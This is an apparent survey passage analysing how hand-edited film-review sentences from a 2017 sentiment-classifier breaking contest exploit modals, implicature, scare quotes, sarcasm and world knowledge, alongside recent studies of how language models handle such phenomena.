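The two teams' labels don't contradict each other, but the positive label for "should have been" needs some defence. Both modals suggest that the film was not a blockbuster. "Should" adds that it ought to have been, and there are two ways to understand that:

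- The film deserved a larger audience than it got, which is praise.
- The makers ought to have produced a hit and didn't, which is criticism.

"It should have been a blockbuster" is more likely to be praise, because "blockbuster" refers to commercial success and good films often sell badly. "It should have been a gorgeous adaptation" is almost certainly a complaint, because "gorgeous" describes quality. The sentiment therefore depends as much on the words that follow "should have been" as on the phrase itself, and a rule that treats the phrase as praise would fail on many reviews.

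There is also no reliable rule for deciding whether the event happened. *Yseop at SemEval-2020 Task 5* (2020) describes an attempt to detect counterfactuals, statements about what did not happen, with grammatical patterns. Sentences with "could have", "would have" or "should have" were hard to classify by rule because they often don't imply a counterfactual.

In ratings collected by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, modals made positive words less positive in 231 of 258 phrases, but the average drop was about a third of that for negators. A modal alone therefore tends to weaken praise without turning it into criticism. Any further shift toward criticism comes from the reader's guess about why a reviewer would mention a possibility instead of a fact, and the raters had little basis for such a guess because they saw the phrases out of context. The contest allowed only positive and negative labels,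 so the breakers could not label a sentence as mildly disappointed or unclear.

### From romantic comedy to horror film

Some Ohio State edits changed the genre of a film. In one pair, the original review calls *The Break-Up* "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" and describes it as time spent with "two unpleasant people during a miserable time in their lives". The edited version calls it "a grimly compelling horror film" and keeps the description. The original is negative and the edited version is positive, because misery is a fault in a romantic comedy but may suit a horror film. Five of the six systems mislabelled the edited version.

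Mahler and colleagues recognised that this might count as world knowledge, but kept it in the semantic category because the sentiment depends on the meaning of the genre word. Their reasoning is partly convincing, since anyone who knows the term "horror film" knows that such films are meant to frighten people. But a reader also has to know that audiences may enjoy spending an hour and 45 minutes with unpleasant characters. The team separated out world knowledge because such edits rely on knowledge from outside language, and knowledge of what audiences enjoy seems to be of that kind.

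A more serious flaw is that the edit changes the reviewer's explicit verdict as well as the genre, since "a grim excuse for" is an insult and "compelling" is praise. "A grimly compelling romantic comedy" would also be positive, so a classifier could label both sentences correctly without knowing anything about genres. Polanyi and Zaenen's scheme would do roughly that, because it ignores words that describe the characters and their lives, which leaves "excuse" in one sentence and "compelling" in the other.

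The extra praise should have made the edited sentence easier to classify, so the five errors are more striking. But they are not evidence about genre, because the classifiers may have given too little weight to "compelling" next to "grimly", "unpleasant", "miserable" and perhaps "horror" itself. A better test would change only the name of the genre, such as by describing *The Break-Up* as "a romantic comedy" in one version and "a horror film" in the other. Only the description would then convey the sentiment, although people might disagree more about the correct label.

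### Shifters in recent language models

Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests language models on "too", "enough" or modals in reviews. The closest studies use other kinds of text, so they show whether models can interpret these words but not how often models misjudge reviews that contain them.

The most direct evidence on "too" comes from *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which tested people and 31 models on sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take this to mean that every head injury deserves attention. Literally, it means that any head injury can be ignored, however trivial it is, so the correct answer to "Can you ignore head injuries?" is yes.

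People answered 28% of these questions correctly after the words were flashed one at a time. GPT-5 scored 83%, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 64%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high made almost no difference. The stronger models were evidently better than hurried readers at following the wording when it conflicted with common sense. But a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 69%, above o3, so a high score on yes-or-no questions doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of "too". The sentences also combine "too" with "no" and "ignored", so it is hard to tell which word causes an error.

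Results for "so ... that", as in "so much fun that it becomes contagious", depend on how models are tested. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024) tested whether models could tell when removing "so" changes the meaning. "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because the second sentence can mean that the crying was the reason for the happiness. Models were right less than 10% of the time on such sentences, mostly because they tended to say that the second sentence followed from the first. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) examined the probabilities that models give to words in many of the same cases, and often found strong signals even for subtle properties of a construction. A model can therefore be sensitive to the construction and still answer a question about it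 wrongly, much as the negation experiments found for "not".

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models how far they agreed with 239 policy statements and with edited versions. Some edits reversed the meaning using "not" or an opposite, such as "unable" for "able". A consistent model that agreed with the original should disagree with the reversed version. Among the pairs where a model took a clear position on both statements, the researchers counted how often its answers were inconsistent.

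Edits that reversed the meaning caused more of these errors than edits that preserved it, such as changing active voice to passive. Each model's highest error rate on any type of edit ranged from 14.3% for Qwen3-14B to 27.0% for Gemma-3-4B. The larger model in each family made fewer errors, but it also gave more answers close to neutral, which were not counted. Opinions about policy differ from reviews because the model reports whether it agrees with them instead of identifying someone else's view.

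The tests of degree words and modals are less relevant. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) studies how models convert words such as "slightly" into numbers when they operate software tools, and *Does Language Model Understand Language?* (2025) includes modals in a test built on the similarity of sentence pairs, but neither paper concerns evaluations.

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) gives an example from an Amazon review: "Would be great to have on my tablet instead of carrying the book." The task was to decide whether the sentence was counterfactual. A language model classified it as counterfactual, on the grounds that "would be great" describes a situation that hasn't happened. The gold label was non-counterfactual, because the dataset doesn't count wishes about the future. The paper suggests that the model's reading may be linguistically plausible but not match the dataset's convention.

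## Changes that rely on what a speaker implies

In their pragmatic edits, Mahler and colleagues relied on readers to infer the sentiment from general principles of communication. They excluded inferences that depend on context or on facts from outside language. But most of their examples depend on context, because they would mean something different outside a film review.

### Grice's maxims and missing praise

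The best-known account of these principles is an essay by the philosopher Paul Grice, "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice proposed that people interpret each other on the assumption that everyone is cooperating or, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, trying to communicate sensibly. Cooperative speakers follow a set of maxims, and the Ohio State team used three of them:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more.
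- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.

Speakers sometimes break a maxim so openly that nobody could take it for carelessness. Grice called this flouting a maxim, and called what the listener infers a conversational implicature. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is bad at philosophy but doesn't want to say so.

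The Ohio State team's edit of "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film" works in a similar way. The team labelled the edited version negative, and a reader can reach that verdict in five steps:

1. A review should tell the reader whether the film is any good.
2. "I think it's a film" tells the reader nothing new, so it flouts the maxim of quantity.
3. The reviewer has seen the film and could easily have written more.
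4. If the reviewer is still cooperating, there must be a reason for leaving out any praise. The likely reason is that praise would have been false, which would violate the maxim of quality.
5. The reviewer therefore doesn't think the film is good.

The fourth step is the weakest. The reviewer left out criticism too, so the same reasoning could show that the film isn't bad. In the reference letter, missing praise implies a negative opinion because teachers are reluctant to criticise their students in writing, but film critics aren't known for such reluctance. The review's negative implication may come more from its wording, since "I think" suggests some doubt about whether the thing is even a film.

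Five of the six systems mislabelled the edited sentence. Without "sweet", it contains no word of praise or blame, so a word-counting classifier has almost no evidence of its sentiment.

The team's example for the maxim of relation changes "The performances are uniformly superb" to "The marketing was uniformly superb", and all six systems mislabelled the result. A reader of a review wants to know about the film, and marketing isn't part of it. Praising the marketing instead suggests that the reviewer couldn't truthfully praise the acting or the script.

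This inference depends on the sentence being the whole review, or at least its main verdict. If the next sentence were "So was the film", the implicature would disappear. The inference also depends on the reader caring about the film and not the campaign, because in an advertising magazine the same sentence would be plain praise. The label is right only if the classifier is meant to identify the reviewer's opinion of the film. The reviewer clearly likes the marketing, so someone rating the sentence by itself might reasonably call it positive.

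Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, built a program that follows this kind of derivation. A language model proposes interpretations of a remark and judges which maxims the speaker may have violated, and fixed rules combine the answers. Across three case studies of different kinds of pragmatic reasoning, the language models were good at proposing alternatives, and better at intuitive judgements than at judgements that depend on a theory. A model might therefore suggest that a reviewer disliked a film but fail to identify which maxim supports that conclusion.

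### Scare quotes and other punctuation

Scare quotes are quotation marks that distance a writer from a word. The Ohio State team changed "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks" by putting "terrific" in quotation marks and labelled the result negative.

According to *Punctuation in Quoted Speech*, quotation marks always indicate that someone other than the writer said or thought the words, even if the writer doesn't identify that person. So when a reviewer puts "terrific" in quotation marks, the judgement isn't the reviewer's own. To label the sentence negative, a reader also has to guess why the reviewer would disown a compliment, and the usual reason is disagreement. But the reviewer may instead be quoting another critic with approval, or using the marks for emphasis, as some people do.

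The team submitted two pairs that differ only in scare quotes, and both broke all six systems. The systems may have failed simply because they strip out punctuation before classifying a sentence, which makes the two versions identical. A system that does this fails on every scare-quote pair, even if it could have interpreted the quotation marks, so these results are not strong evidence that the systems couldn't interpret sarcasm.

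Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected this sort of filtering when every system failed on one of the Utrecht pairs. They had made the comment "Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense" positive by adding the grade "A+". A person has to reconcile the grade with the complaints, and will probably conclude that the reviewer enjoyed the nonsense. The grade could also be sarcastic, although nothing else in the comment suggests that.

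In another pair, the Utrecht team took a list of complaints that begins with "Flawed" and ends with "poorly developed", put it in quotation marks and added "What do they know." The reviewer is now dismissing other people's criticism. None of the systems recognised the change. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil argued that the edit would work even without the quotation marks, because one person could hardly hold both opinions and the second is clearly a retort. The edit resembles the Ohio State one that began "Many have told me", but with criticism in place of praise. Here too the reader has to infer the reviewer's own opinion, since rejecting a complaint about a film isn't quite the same as liking it.

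### Clause order and concession

One of the Ohio State reviews begins "The sentiments are right on the money" and continues "but the execution never quite filled me with holiday cheer". The team swapped the two clauses around "but" and changed the label from negative to positive, because the clause after "but" often expresses the overall verdict. Four of the six systems mislabelled the new version.

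Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order will always fail on this pair. The two simplest systems in the contest come close to ignoring it, because they track word order only within runs of two or three words. Swapping the clauses changes only the few runs where the clauses begin and end.

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil explained the effect as concession. The first part of a concessive sentence raises an expectation and the second part denies it, which puts the emphasis on the second. In "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless", the reviewer concedes a small merit and then gives the verdict. The Utrecht team changed this to "It's not harmless, sure, but it's also not charmless" and labelled it positive. Many systems had difficulty with both sentences. The edit negates both clauses without reordering them, so a classifier has to handle two negations as well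 as the concession. "Not charmless" is also faint praise, so some readers might not label the sentence positive.

It's debatable whether these edits depend on reasoning about the speaker. Polanyi and Zaenen used a fixed rule for "however", and a similar rule for "but" would label the holiday film correctly without reference to what the reviewer intended.

Such a rule would still need to identify the sentiment of each clause correctly. The Ohio State team also swapped the clauses in "Big on slogans, but low on personality" and labelled both versions negative, because being big on slogans isn't a merit. The pair broke no system, and it could never break a classifier that ignored word order, because the correct label is the same for both versions. The slogan pair therefore always hides a classifier's failure to use word order, which the holiday pair always exposes.

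### Questions, requests and laughter

The Utrecht team also changed "An exceptional science fiction film..." into the question "Is this an exceptional science fiction film...?" Many systems missed the change to negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil reasoned that a reviewer who thought the film was exceptional would have said so, which is an application of the maxim of quantity, though they didn't name it. They added the condition that the context is a film review, where readers expect an answer rather than a question. But a critic might open a glowing review with this question and answer "yes" in the next sentence.

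Their edit of "more of the same..." to "more of the same, please!" depends on words that the writer left out. A reader completes the original as "This is more of the same", a complaint about a lack of originality. "Please" turns the phrase into a request, "Give me more of the same", and people usually ask for more of what they like. Many systems did badly on the edited version. But a classifier could learn "please" and the exclamation mark as signs of enthusiasm, given enough training examples, and get it right without reconstructing the missing words.

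In three other Utrecht pairs, a feeling that the film produces differs from the reviewer's opinion of it:

| Original | Edited version | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Sharp dialogue and detailed observations" make it funnier than expected | "Horrible dialogue and abysmal acting" make it funnier than expected | positive to negative |
| an actor's "humorless intensity that's unnerving" | "humorless intensity that's hilarious" | negative to positive |
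| "moments of staggering emotional power" | "moments of staggering emotional pain" | positive in both |

Laughter is a good sign if the filmmakers intended it and usually a bad one if they didn't. The first pair is an easy test of this distinction because "horrible" and "abysmal" are obvious cues for the negative label. The label is less certain, because some people enjoy unintentionally funny films, and one of the team's tests for a positive label was whether they would watch the film.

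The label for the "hilarious" version has a similar problem, because humourless intensity that makes people laugh could be a fine comic performance or a serious one that failed. Ettinger and colleagues published each system's answers for this pair. Strawman and one of the Melbourne networks labelled both versions correctly. The organisers' n-gram model and DCNN got the original wrong, while the other Melbourne network and RNTN got the edited version wrong.

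The results for the "pain" pair are clearer. Strawman and the n-gram model switched to negative when "pain" replaced "power", as expected of systems that depend on short runs of words. The three convolutional networks kept the correct label, and RNTN got both versions wrong.

### Is "dull new work" sarcastic?

The Ohio State team submitted one pair with the rationale "Sarcasm (single cue)". The original sentence praises a film that "proves that fresh new work can be done in the horror genre" by a director with a "shadowy muse". The edit replaces "fresh" with "dull" and changes the label to negative.

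This is arguably sarcasm. "Proves that ... can be done" usually introduces an achievement, but people already know that a horror film can be dull. The reviewer seems to congratulate the director on a failure, and a reader who notices the mismatch will hear mockery.

But a classifier can label the sentence correctly without detecting the mismatch, because "dull" is already a criticism. In *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019), people rewrote ironic tweets to make their meaning literal, often by negating a word or replacing it with its opposite. For example, "a nice fella", describing Dave, became "a mean fella". The same procedure would change the "terrific" in scare quotes in the contest pairs to something like "terrible", but it would leave "dull" alone.

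A recent definition of sarcasm leads to the same conclusion. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) score the literal wording of a text from −1 to 1, then separately score how people would normally judge the situation it describes. They treat opposite signs as a mark of sarcasm. The scare-quote sentence fits this definition because "terrific" is positive and a poor performance is negative, while the version with "dull" doesn't fit because both scores are negative.

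For a sentiment classifier, then, the pair is a word swap, much like replacing "wonderful" with "horrible", but more systems failed on it than that comparison suggests. Strawman, the n-gram model and DCNN labelled the "dull" version positive, perhaps because the rest of the sentence resembles praise. One of the Melbourne networks labelled both versions negative, so it got the original wrong. Only the other Melbourne network and RNTN got both right.

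### Recent tests that supply a context

No study from 2025 or 2026 tests current models on the contest's pragmatic edits. The closest tests cover implicature and sarcasm in other kinds of text, and some describe the situation or show the preceding conversation. That context makes their examples easier to label fairly than isolated sentences, but also less similar to what the contest tested.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) contains 271 remarks that imply something, each paired with a later remark that cancels the implication. In one example, someone responds to an offer of help by saying that another person was looking for assistance, which implies that the person offering could help that other person. The researchers asked models to judge whether the implied statement was true and compared their judgments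 with ratings from 90 people.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the wording of a question the same and changes the situation in which it is asked. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" might be a request to close the window if a timid guest says it to a host sitting beside a draught. Models had to choose the implied meaning from five options.

| Test | Best model | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
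| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, invented two-turn dialogues | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 91% | 50% |
| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, real conversations | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 78% | 50% |
| Arai and Ren, 400 difficult questions | 67% (OpenAI o3) | 88% | 20% |

The gap between human and model scores is real but probably smaller than it appears in the last row. Arai and Ren selected difficult questions partly because models and people disagreed on them, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept only questions where at least four of five annotators agreed, which tends to raise the human score.

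The kind of error matters more for reviews. Models in Arai and Ren's test often chose interpretations that were too strong for the situation. When an older sibling offered to carry shopping for a younger one who was struggling, people took the offer as kind, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The contest classifiers missed implied criticism, whereas a model with this tendency might find criticism in a reviewer's innocent remark.

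A model can also answer correctly without interpreting the word "some". When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the context and the remark, leaving only the statement to be judged, such as "Not all places nail them for tax," two models still got every item right in the group where "some" implies "not all". Both were evidently strongly biased towards judging such statements true, which could explain high scores on the full items.

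Models had particular trouble when a speaker cancelled an implication. On real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its original judgement in 96% of cases when an irrelevant remark followed, but it recognised the implication and then became less confident after a cancelling remark in only 32%. A similar weakness would cause errors on reviews that praise the marketing first and the film afterwards.

Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, reported much lower scores on 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech. Seven models had to identify the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight and reached only 25%, compared with 54% for majority agreement among people. But this task is harder than sentiment classification. After a colleague accidentally undid a day's work, a teammate said, "Well, that went... great", and all three annotators chose sadness. A model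 that answered "anger" would be marked wrong, even though it had correctly recognized the remark as negative. All three annotators agreed on only 14% of the scenarios, so many of the gold labels are uncertain.

*MuSaG* (2025), which tested sarcasm detection in German recordings, found that including an extra 15 seconds around a remark could mislead models, even when the prompt contained the exact sentence to classify. In tests of irony with four possible meanings, *(RSA)^2* (2025) found that language models leaned towards literal interpretations and towards options that repeated words from the original remark. Explicitly accounting for the possibility that the speaker was being ironic reduced both biases somewhat.

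### Recent tests on single texts

A sentence without context may not contain enough information to identify sarcasm. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, give the example "Yeah, right", which can express agreement or disbelief. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) used Reddit comments whose writers had marked their own sarcasm, and noted that many made sense only with the image or article from the original post. It therefore kept longer comments and showed models the post and the reply together.

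Inoshita and Mizuno tested single texts without conversation history. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, of the older model BERT after training on each dataset, and of the researchers' method.

| Method | Political forum comments | Larger set of forum comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 65.5% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no extra training | 72.5% | 76.8% | 69.9% |
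| Inoshita and Mizuno's method | 74.5% | 79.1% | 71.4% |

Their method uses GPT-4.1-mini to invent a plausible situation for the text, judge how people would normally evaluate that situation, and estimate whether the speaker intended sarcasm. A simple statistical model then combines the scores. On average, this improved on asking GPT-4.1-mini directly by only about two percentage points, so the invented context was at best a weak substitute for the real one.

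Asking models for more elaborate reasoning had mixed effects. Three prompts designed to make GPT-4.1-mini look for contradictions and other cues slightly reduced its average accuracy. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step reasoning improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's irony detection in tweets by up to 46%, while GPT-4o-mini did best when given worked examples. These are all small or older models, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

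*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news. The sentences were mixed with words from other languages, and generic tags replaced the names of people and places. Among the newer models, without extra training, GPT-5 mini scored 69.5% and Gemma 4 31B 68.1% on a measure that gives equal weight to satirical and factual sentences. Older open models scored 37–55%. The mixture of languages and the missing names make the task harder than recognising satire in an ordinary article, so the improvement between generations is more informative than the scores.

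Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on inferences like the one in "I think it's a film". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, they tested whether models infer "not all" from "some", "not both" from "or", and similar limits from evaluative words, such as "not good" from "adequate". They then varied how much reasoning each model wrote before answering.

More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to draw the inference from "some", from "or", or from both. For GPT-5, the rate fell by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 for "or" between minimal and high effort. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points, the model often accepted "not all" early on and rejected it later. The literal answer is logically correct, because "some jokes work" is true even if they all do, but a reviewer who writes it probably means that others don't.

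With evaluative words, by contrast, more reasoning led GPT-5 to infer the implied limit 7.5 percentage points more often and Qwen3-8B 5.5 points more often, although the smaller Qwen3-4B did so less often. Qwen3-8B also improved by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers presented with their questions. More reasoning might therefore help a model recognise that "adequate" is faint praise but also make it interpret "some" more literally.

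Most of these tests measure whether models recognise sarcasm or an implied statement, which a sentiment classifier may not need to do. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) ran a sentiment classifier, a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets, on 867 sarcastic tweets and 2,601 others. Its average confidence was 0.741 on the sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the rest. The tweets had no gold labels for sentiment, so the experiment couldn't measure how often sarcasm led to a wrong answer. But such a small difference in confidence would give users little warning of which tweets were sarcastic.

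## Changes that rely on knowledge of the world

A reader who hasn't heard of the novelist E. L. James can't tell whether calling a film "EL James-ian" is a compliment. Mahler and colleagues kept edits like this apart from pragmatic ones because understanding them requires facts from outside language. An example of a pragmatic edit is praise for a film's marketing, which someone who knows nothing about films could still recognize as criticism in a review.

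The distinction helps diagnose errors, since a classifier could handle everything reviewers imply and still fail for lack of a fact. The Ohio State team's world-knowledge edits had the lowest break rate of the four kinds. But the team chose the three pairs it published because they caused errors, and each made five or six of the six systems fail. The table shows these pairs and one from Utrecht. Every edit changes the correct label from positive to negative.

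| Original | Edited version | Fact the new label depends on | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "precision of a Dario Argento horror film" | "precision of a Jim Carrey comedy film" | Carrey's comedies are neither creepy nor precise | 6 of 6 |
| "Shakespearean in its violence" | "EL James-ian in its violence" | critics rank James far below Shakespeare | "a few" |
| "light as a feather on the wind" | "light as a brick on the wind" | bricks are heavy | 5 of 6 |
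| "An inspiring story for teens and up" | "An inspiring story for racists" | most people despise racists | 6 of 6 |

### Comparisons with a named person or work

The first review says that a film unfolds with "creepy elegance" and the precision of a film by Argento, an Italian director known for stylish horror. Argento's films are very precise, so the comparison is praise. The edited sentence replaces him with Carrey, an American actor famous for broad physical comedy. If Carrey's comedies aren't precise, the edited sentence means that the film lacks precision, which is a criticism.

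A classifier therefore has to know about Carrey and also combine the words correctly. "Elegance" and "precision" describe the film only through the comparison, and a program that applies them to the film directly will label both versions positive, whatever it knows about Carrey. The six errors don't show whether a system lacked the knowledge or misread the comparison. A control sentence could show this by supplying the missing fact, for example by ending "of a clumsy, careless film". A system that also got the control wrong would have a problem with comparisons.

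The edit also helps readers by changing "with the" to "with all the", a phrase that often introduces an insult, as in "with all the grace of a falling piano". A reader who has never heard of Carrey can also infer from the word "comedy" that creepiness is out of place. Someone who knows Carrey's films might even dispute the label, since physical comedy can require very precise timing.

The Utrecht pair comes from a review of the thriller *Oldboy*. Besides replacing Shakespeare with James, the edit changes images "worthy of Samuel Beckett or Dostoyevsky" to images worthy of "Paulo Coelho quotes". Staliūnaitė and Bonfil cited an earlier claim that proper nouns occur mostly in neutral or objective sentences, and offered this pair as evidence that names can carry sentiment.

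A reader also has to decide which of a person's qualities the comparison is about. *The Michael Jordan of Greatness* (Fischer and Jäschke, 2019) studies a related device, with the example "the Mozart of chess", a description of the champion Magnus Carlsen. "Of chess" indicates where the comparison applies, but readers must work out that it concerns talent and not an early death. "In its violence" is less helpful, because James's novels are famous for erotic bondage and "EL James-ian in its violence" could just describe a kind of violence. To read it as an insult, a reader has to think of James's literary standing instead.

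Most systems labelled the original positive, and only a few missed the change to negative. Word weights could explain this more simply than literary knowledge. The gloomy words "violence", "nightmare" and "isolation" appear in both versions, so if "Shakespearean" and "Dostoyevsky" had favourable weights, removing them could have been enough to make the label negative.

### The feather and the brick

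"As light as" normally introduces something very light. A brick isn't light, so the reader concludes that the film is heavy. The reader then has to interpret "heavy" as slow or laboured, which depends on how people talk about films and not on any fact about bricks.

The comparison is also obviously false, so it flouts Grice's maxim of quality, and most readers would call it sarcastic. That makes the edit pragmatic too by the Ohio State team's definitions. The same is true of the Carrey sentence, because readers have to notice that Carrey's comedies lack the quality they supposedly exemplify. In both cases, readers need a fact to recognize the falsehood and a general principle of communication to infer the criticism from it. The category works best as a label for the knowledge a sentence requires in addition to pragmatic reasoning.

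A classifier could also fail before reaching either step, because "pretty" and "light" are favourable words in a review and "brick" has no obvious sentiment to offset them.

### Praise for a discredited audience

The "racists" edit changes who is supposed to enjoy the film. Mahler and colleagues reasoned that if people with a bad reputation value something, a reviewer who mentions this is probably criticising it.

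Racists like the film, the reviewer dislikes racists, and the reader infers that the reviewer dislikes the film. *Connotation Frames* (2015) proposed recording such attitudes separately for individual verbs. For example, when a writer says that a girl "suffered a botched abortion", the writer feels positively towards the girl, and both of them feel negatively about what happened to her. A program that gives each sentence a single score can't represent these differences. But a dictionary of verbs wouldn't be enough to interpret the "racists" sentence, because a noun conveys the relevant attitude.

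An audience's bad reputation does not by itself make a phrase negative. "An inspiring story for addicts" is probably praise, although many people disapprove of addiction, because a reader assumes that the story inspires addicts to recover. "An inspiring story for racists" could likewise describe a film that persuades racists to change. The negative label depends on the assumption that the film encourages their racism.

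It is also debatable whether this edit needs facts from outside language. Anyone who knows the word "racist" knows it is nearly always an accusation, so a classifier could treat it as an ordinary unfavourable word. The team classed genre edits as semantic because these depend on the meaning of the genre word, and the same argument would apply here. All six systems still labelled the sentence positive, perhaps because "racists" was rare in the training data or because "inspiring" outweighed it.

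### Disputed reputations and redundant facts

Readers agree that bricks are heavy, but they disagree about which authors are good. James and Coelho have sold millions of books, and an admirer of either might take the edited *Oldboy* review as a compliment. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil asserted that "Shakespearean" is always a compliment, but a reviewer could complain about a thriller's "Shakespearean dialogue". Reputations also change, so a gold label from 2017 may be out of date. A classifier whose output differs from such a label may reflect different information rather than less information.

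Other sentences can be classified without knowledge of the world. One Ohio State original says that a film is unlike *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, "which this movie wants so desperately to be", and that it offers nothing to engage the brain. The edit removes the second complaint but keeps the comparison, and both versions are negative. The edited version should require a reader to know that *Raiders* is a good film, but "wants so desperately to be" conveys failure even to someone who has never heard of it. The pair broke no system, and Mahler and colleagues suspected that such leftover wording had made it too easy.

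### Later tests of figurative comparisons

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui et al., 2022) introduces Fig-QA, a much larger collection of pairs like the feather and the brick. It contains 10,256 figurative sentences written by crowd workers. The two sentences in a pair begin the same way but differ in meaning, such as "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood". A model has to choose between two literal meanings, in this case that she was committed or uncommitted.

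On single sentences, people scored 94.4%, while the largest version of GPT-3 scored 68.4% without extra training. When both sentences in a pair had to be right, people scored 89.7%, RoBERTa scored 80.4% after training on the task, and a smaller GPT-3 model scored 17.4% without such training, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models tended to choose whichever answer was more probable by itself, regardless of the comparison. A model that gives the same answer to both sentences always gets exactly one right, which the 2017 contest would have counted as a break.

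Liu and colleagues also sorted the test sentences by the knowledge they require. About 68% need facts about everyday objects, and about 17% need cultural knowledge, for instance that the 2019 film of *Cats* was a disaster. The trained RoBERTa scored 91.2% on the everyday-object sentences, where people scored 95.4%, and 83.7% on the cultural ones, where people scored 90.0%. Training helped less with the cultural sentences, probably because learning about one film or custom reveals little about another.

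Both people and models made many errors on what Liu and colleagues called "sarcastic" metaphors, such as "as bubbly as still water". Someone who associates "bubbly" with liveliness and doesn't think about the water will choose the wrong meaning. "As light as a brick" has the same form, so the contest edit belongs to a type that was unusually hard even in Fig-QA.

GPT-4 nearly matched people on single sentences. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reported a score of 91.3%. That score counts as errors the 3.35% of questions on which GPT-4 replied that neither meaning was right. Without those questions, its score was about 94%.

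Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven open models on Fig-QA and four other collections. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest on Fig-QA, at 89.5%. They then had a language model rewrite the metaphors as literal statements, which should have made the questions easier. Larger models usually did worse on the rewritten versions, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 85.2% to 80.6% on Fig-QA. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that success depended more on short sentences and shared wording than on understanding metaphors.

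Their own figures only partly support this. Of the five collections, one had by far the longest sentences and the least similar wording, yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.5% on it, higher than on Fig-QA with its very short sentences. Some of the rewrites also changed the meaning or introduced new metaphors, so part of the drop may come from bad paraphrases. The four smaller models all did better on the literal versions of Fig-QA, as expected if the metaphors were the difficulty.

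### Reputation as evidence and as bias

A classifier can learn to associate a person's name with praise or criticism without learning when that association applies. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on 10,662 film-review sentences. It treated "Spielberg" as a strong sign of praise and "seagal", from the action star Steven Seagal, as a stronger sign of criticism than "failure". *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) also found that a trained model grouped "Spielberg" with words that actually express praise. Wang and Culotta pointed out that such a classifier could mislabel the reviews if Spielberg made a bad film.

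They called a link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. By that standard they judged "Spielberg" spurious. But whether the name is evidence of the reviewer's opinion depends on the sentence, so a single judgment on each word isn't enough. The name is no evidence in "a dull film directed by Spielberg", but it is most of the evidence in "a chase scene worthy of Spielberg".

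Recent studies of bias focus on the first use. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the named person. They kept only sentences that remained sensible with any name, so each sentence's label should have been the same for every politician. They measured the variation by calculating the entropy of each sentence's labels, which is zero if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more evenly mixed.

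Every model was inconsistent in all six languages tested. The models tended to give left-wing and centrist politicians more favourable labels than far-right ones, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and in most cases slightly improved accuracy. The models' knowledge of the politicians had therefore interfered with classifying the sentences.

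In a larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) extended this to countries and companies. They tested 16 open models on sentences that settle the answer. For instance, if X's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", X isn't credible, whether X is Sweden or Algeria. Averaged over several tasks, Sweden scored 0.62 standard deviations above the mean for all countries, and North Korea 1.26 below it. These scores measure shifts in the models' probabilities relative to other names, so they don't show how often a label changed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the shifts may reflect something like world knowledge. A likely example is the low score of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant.

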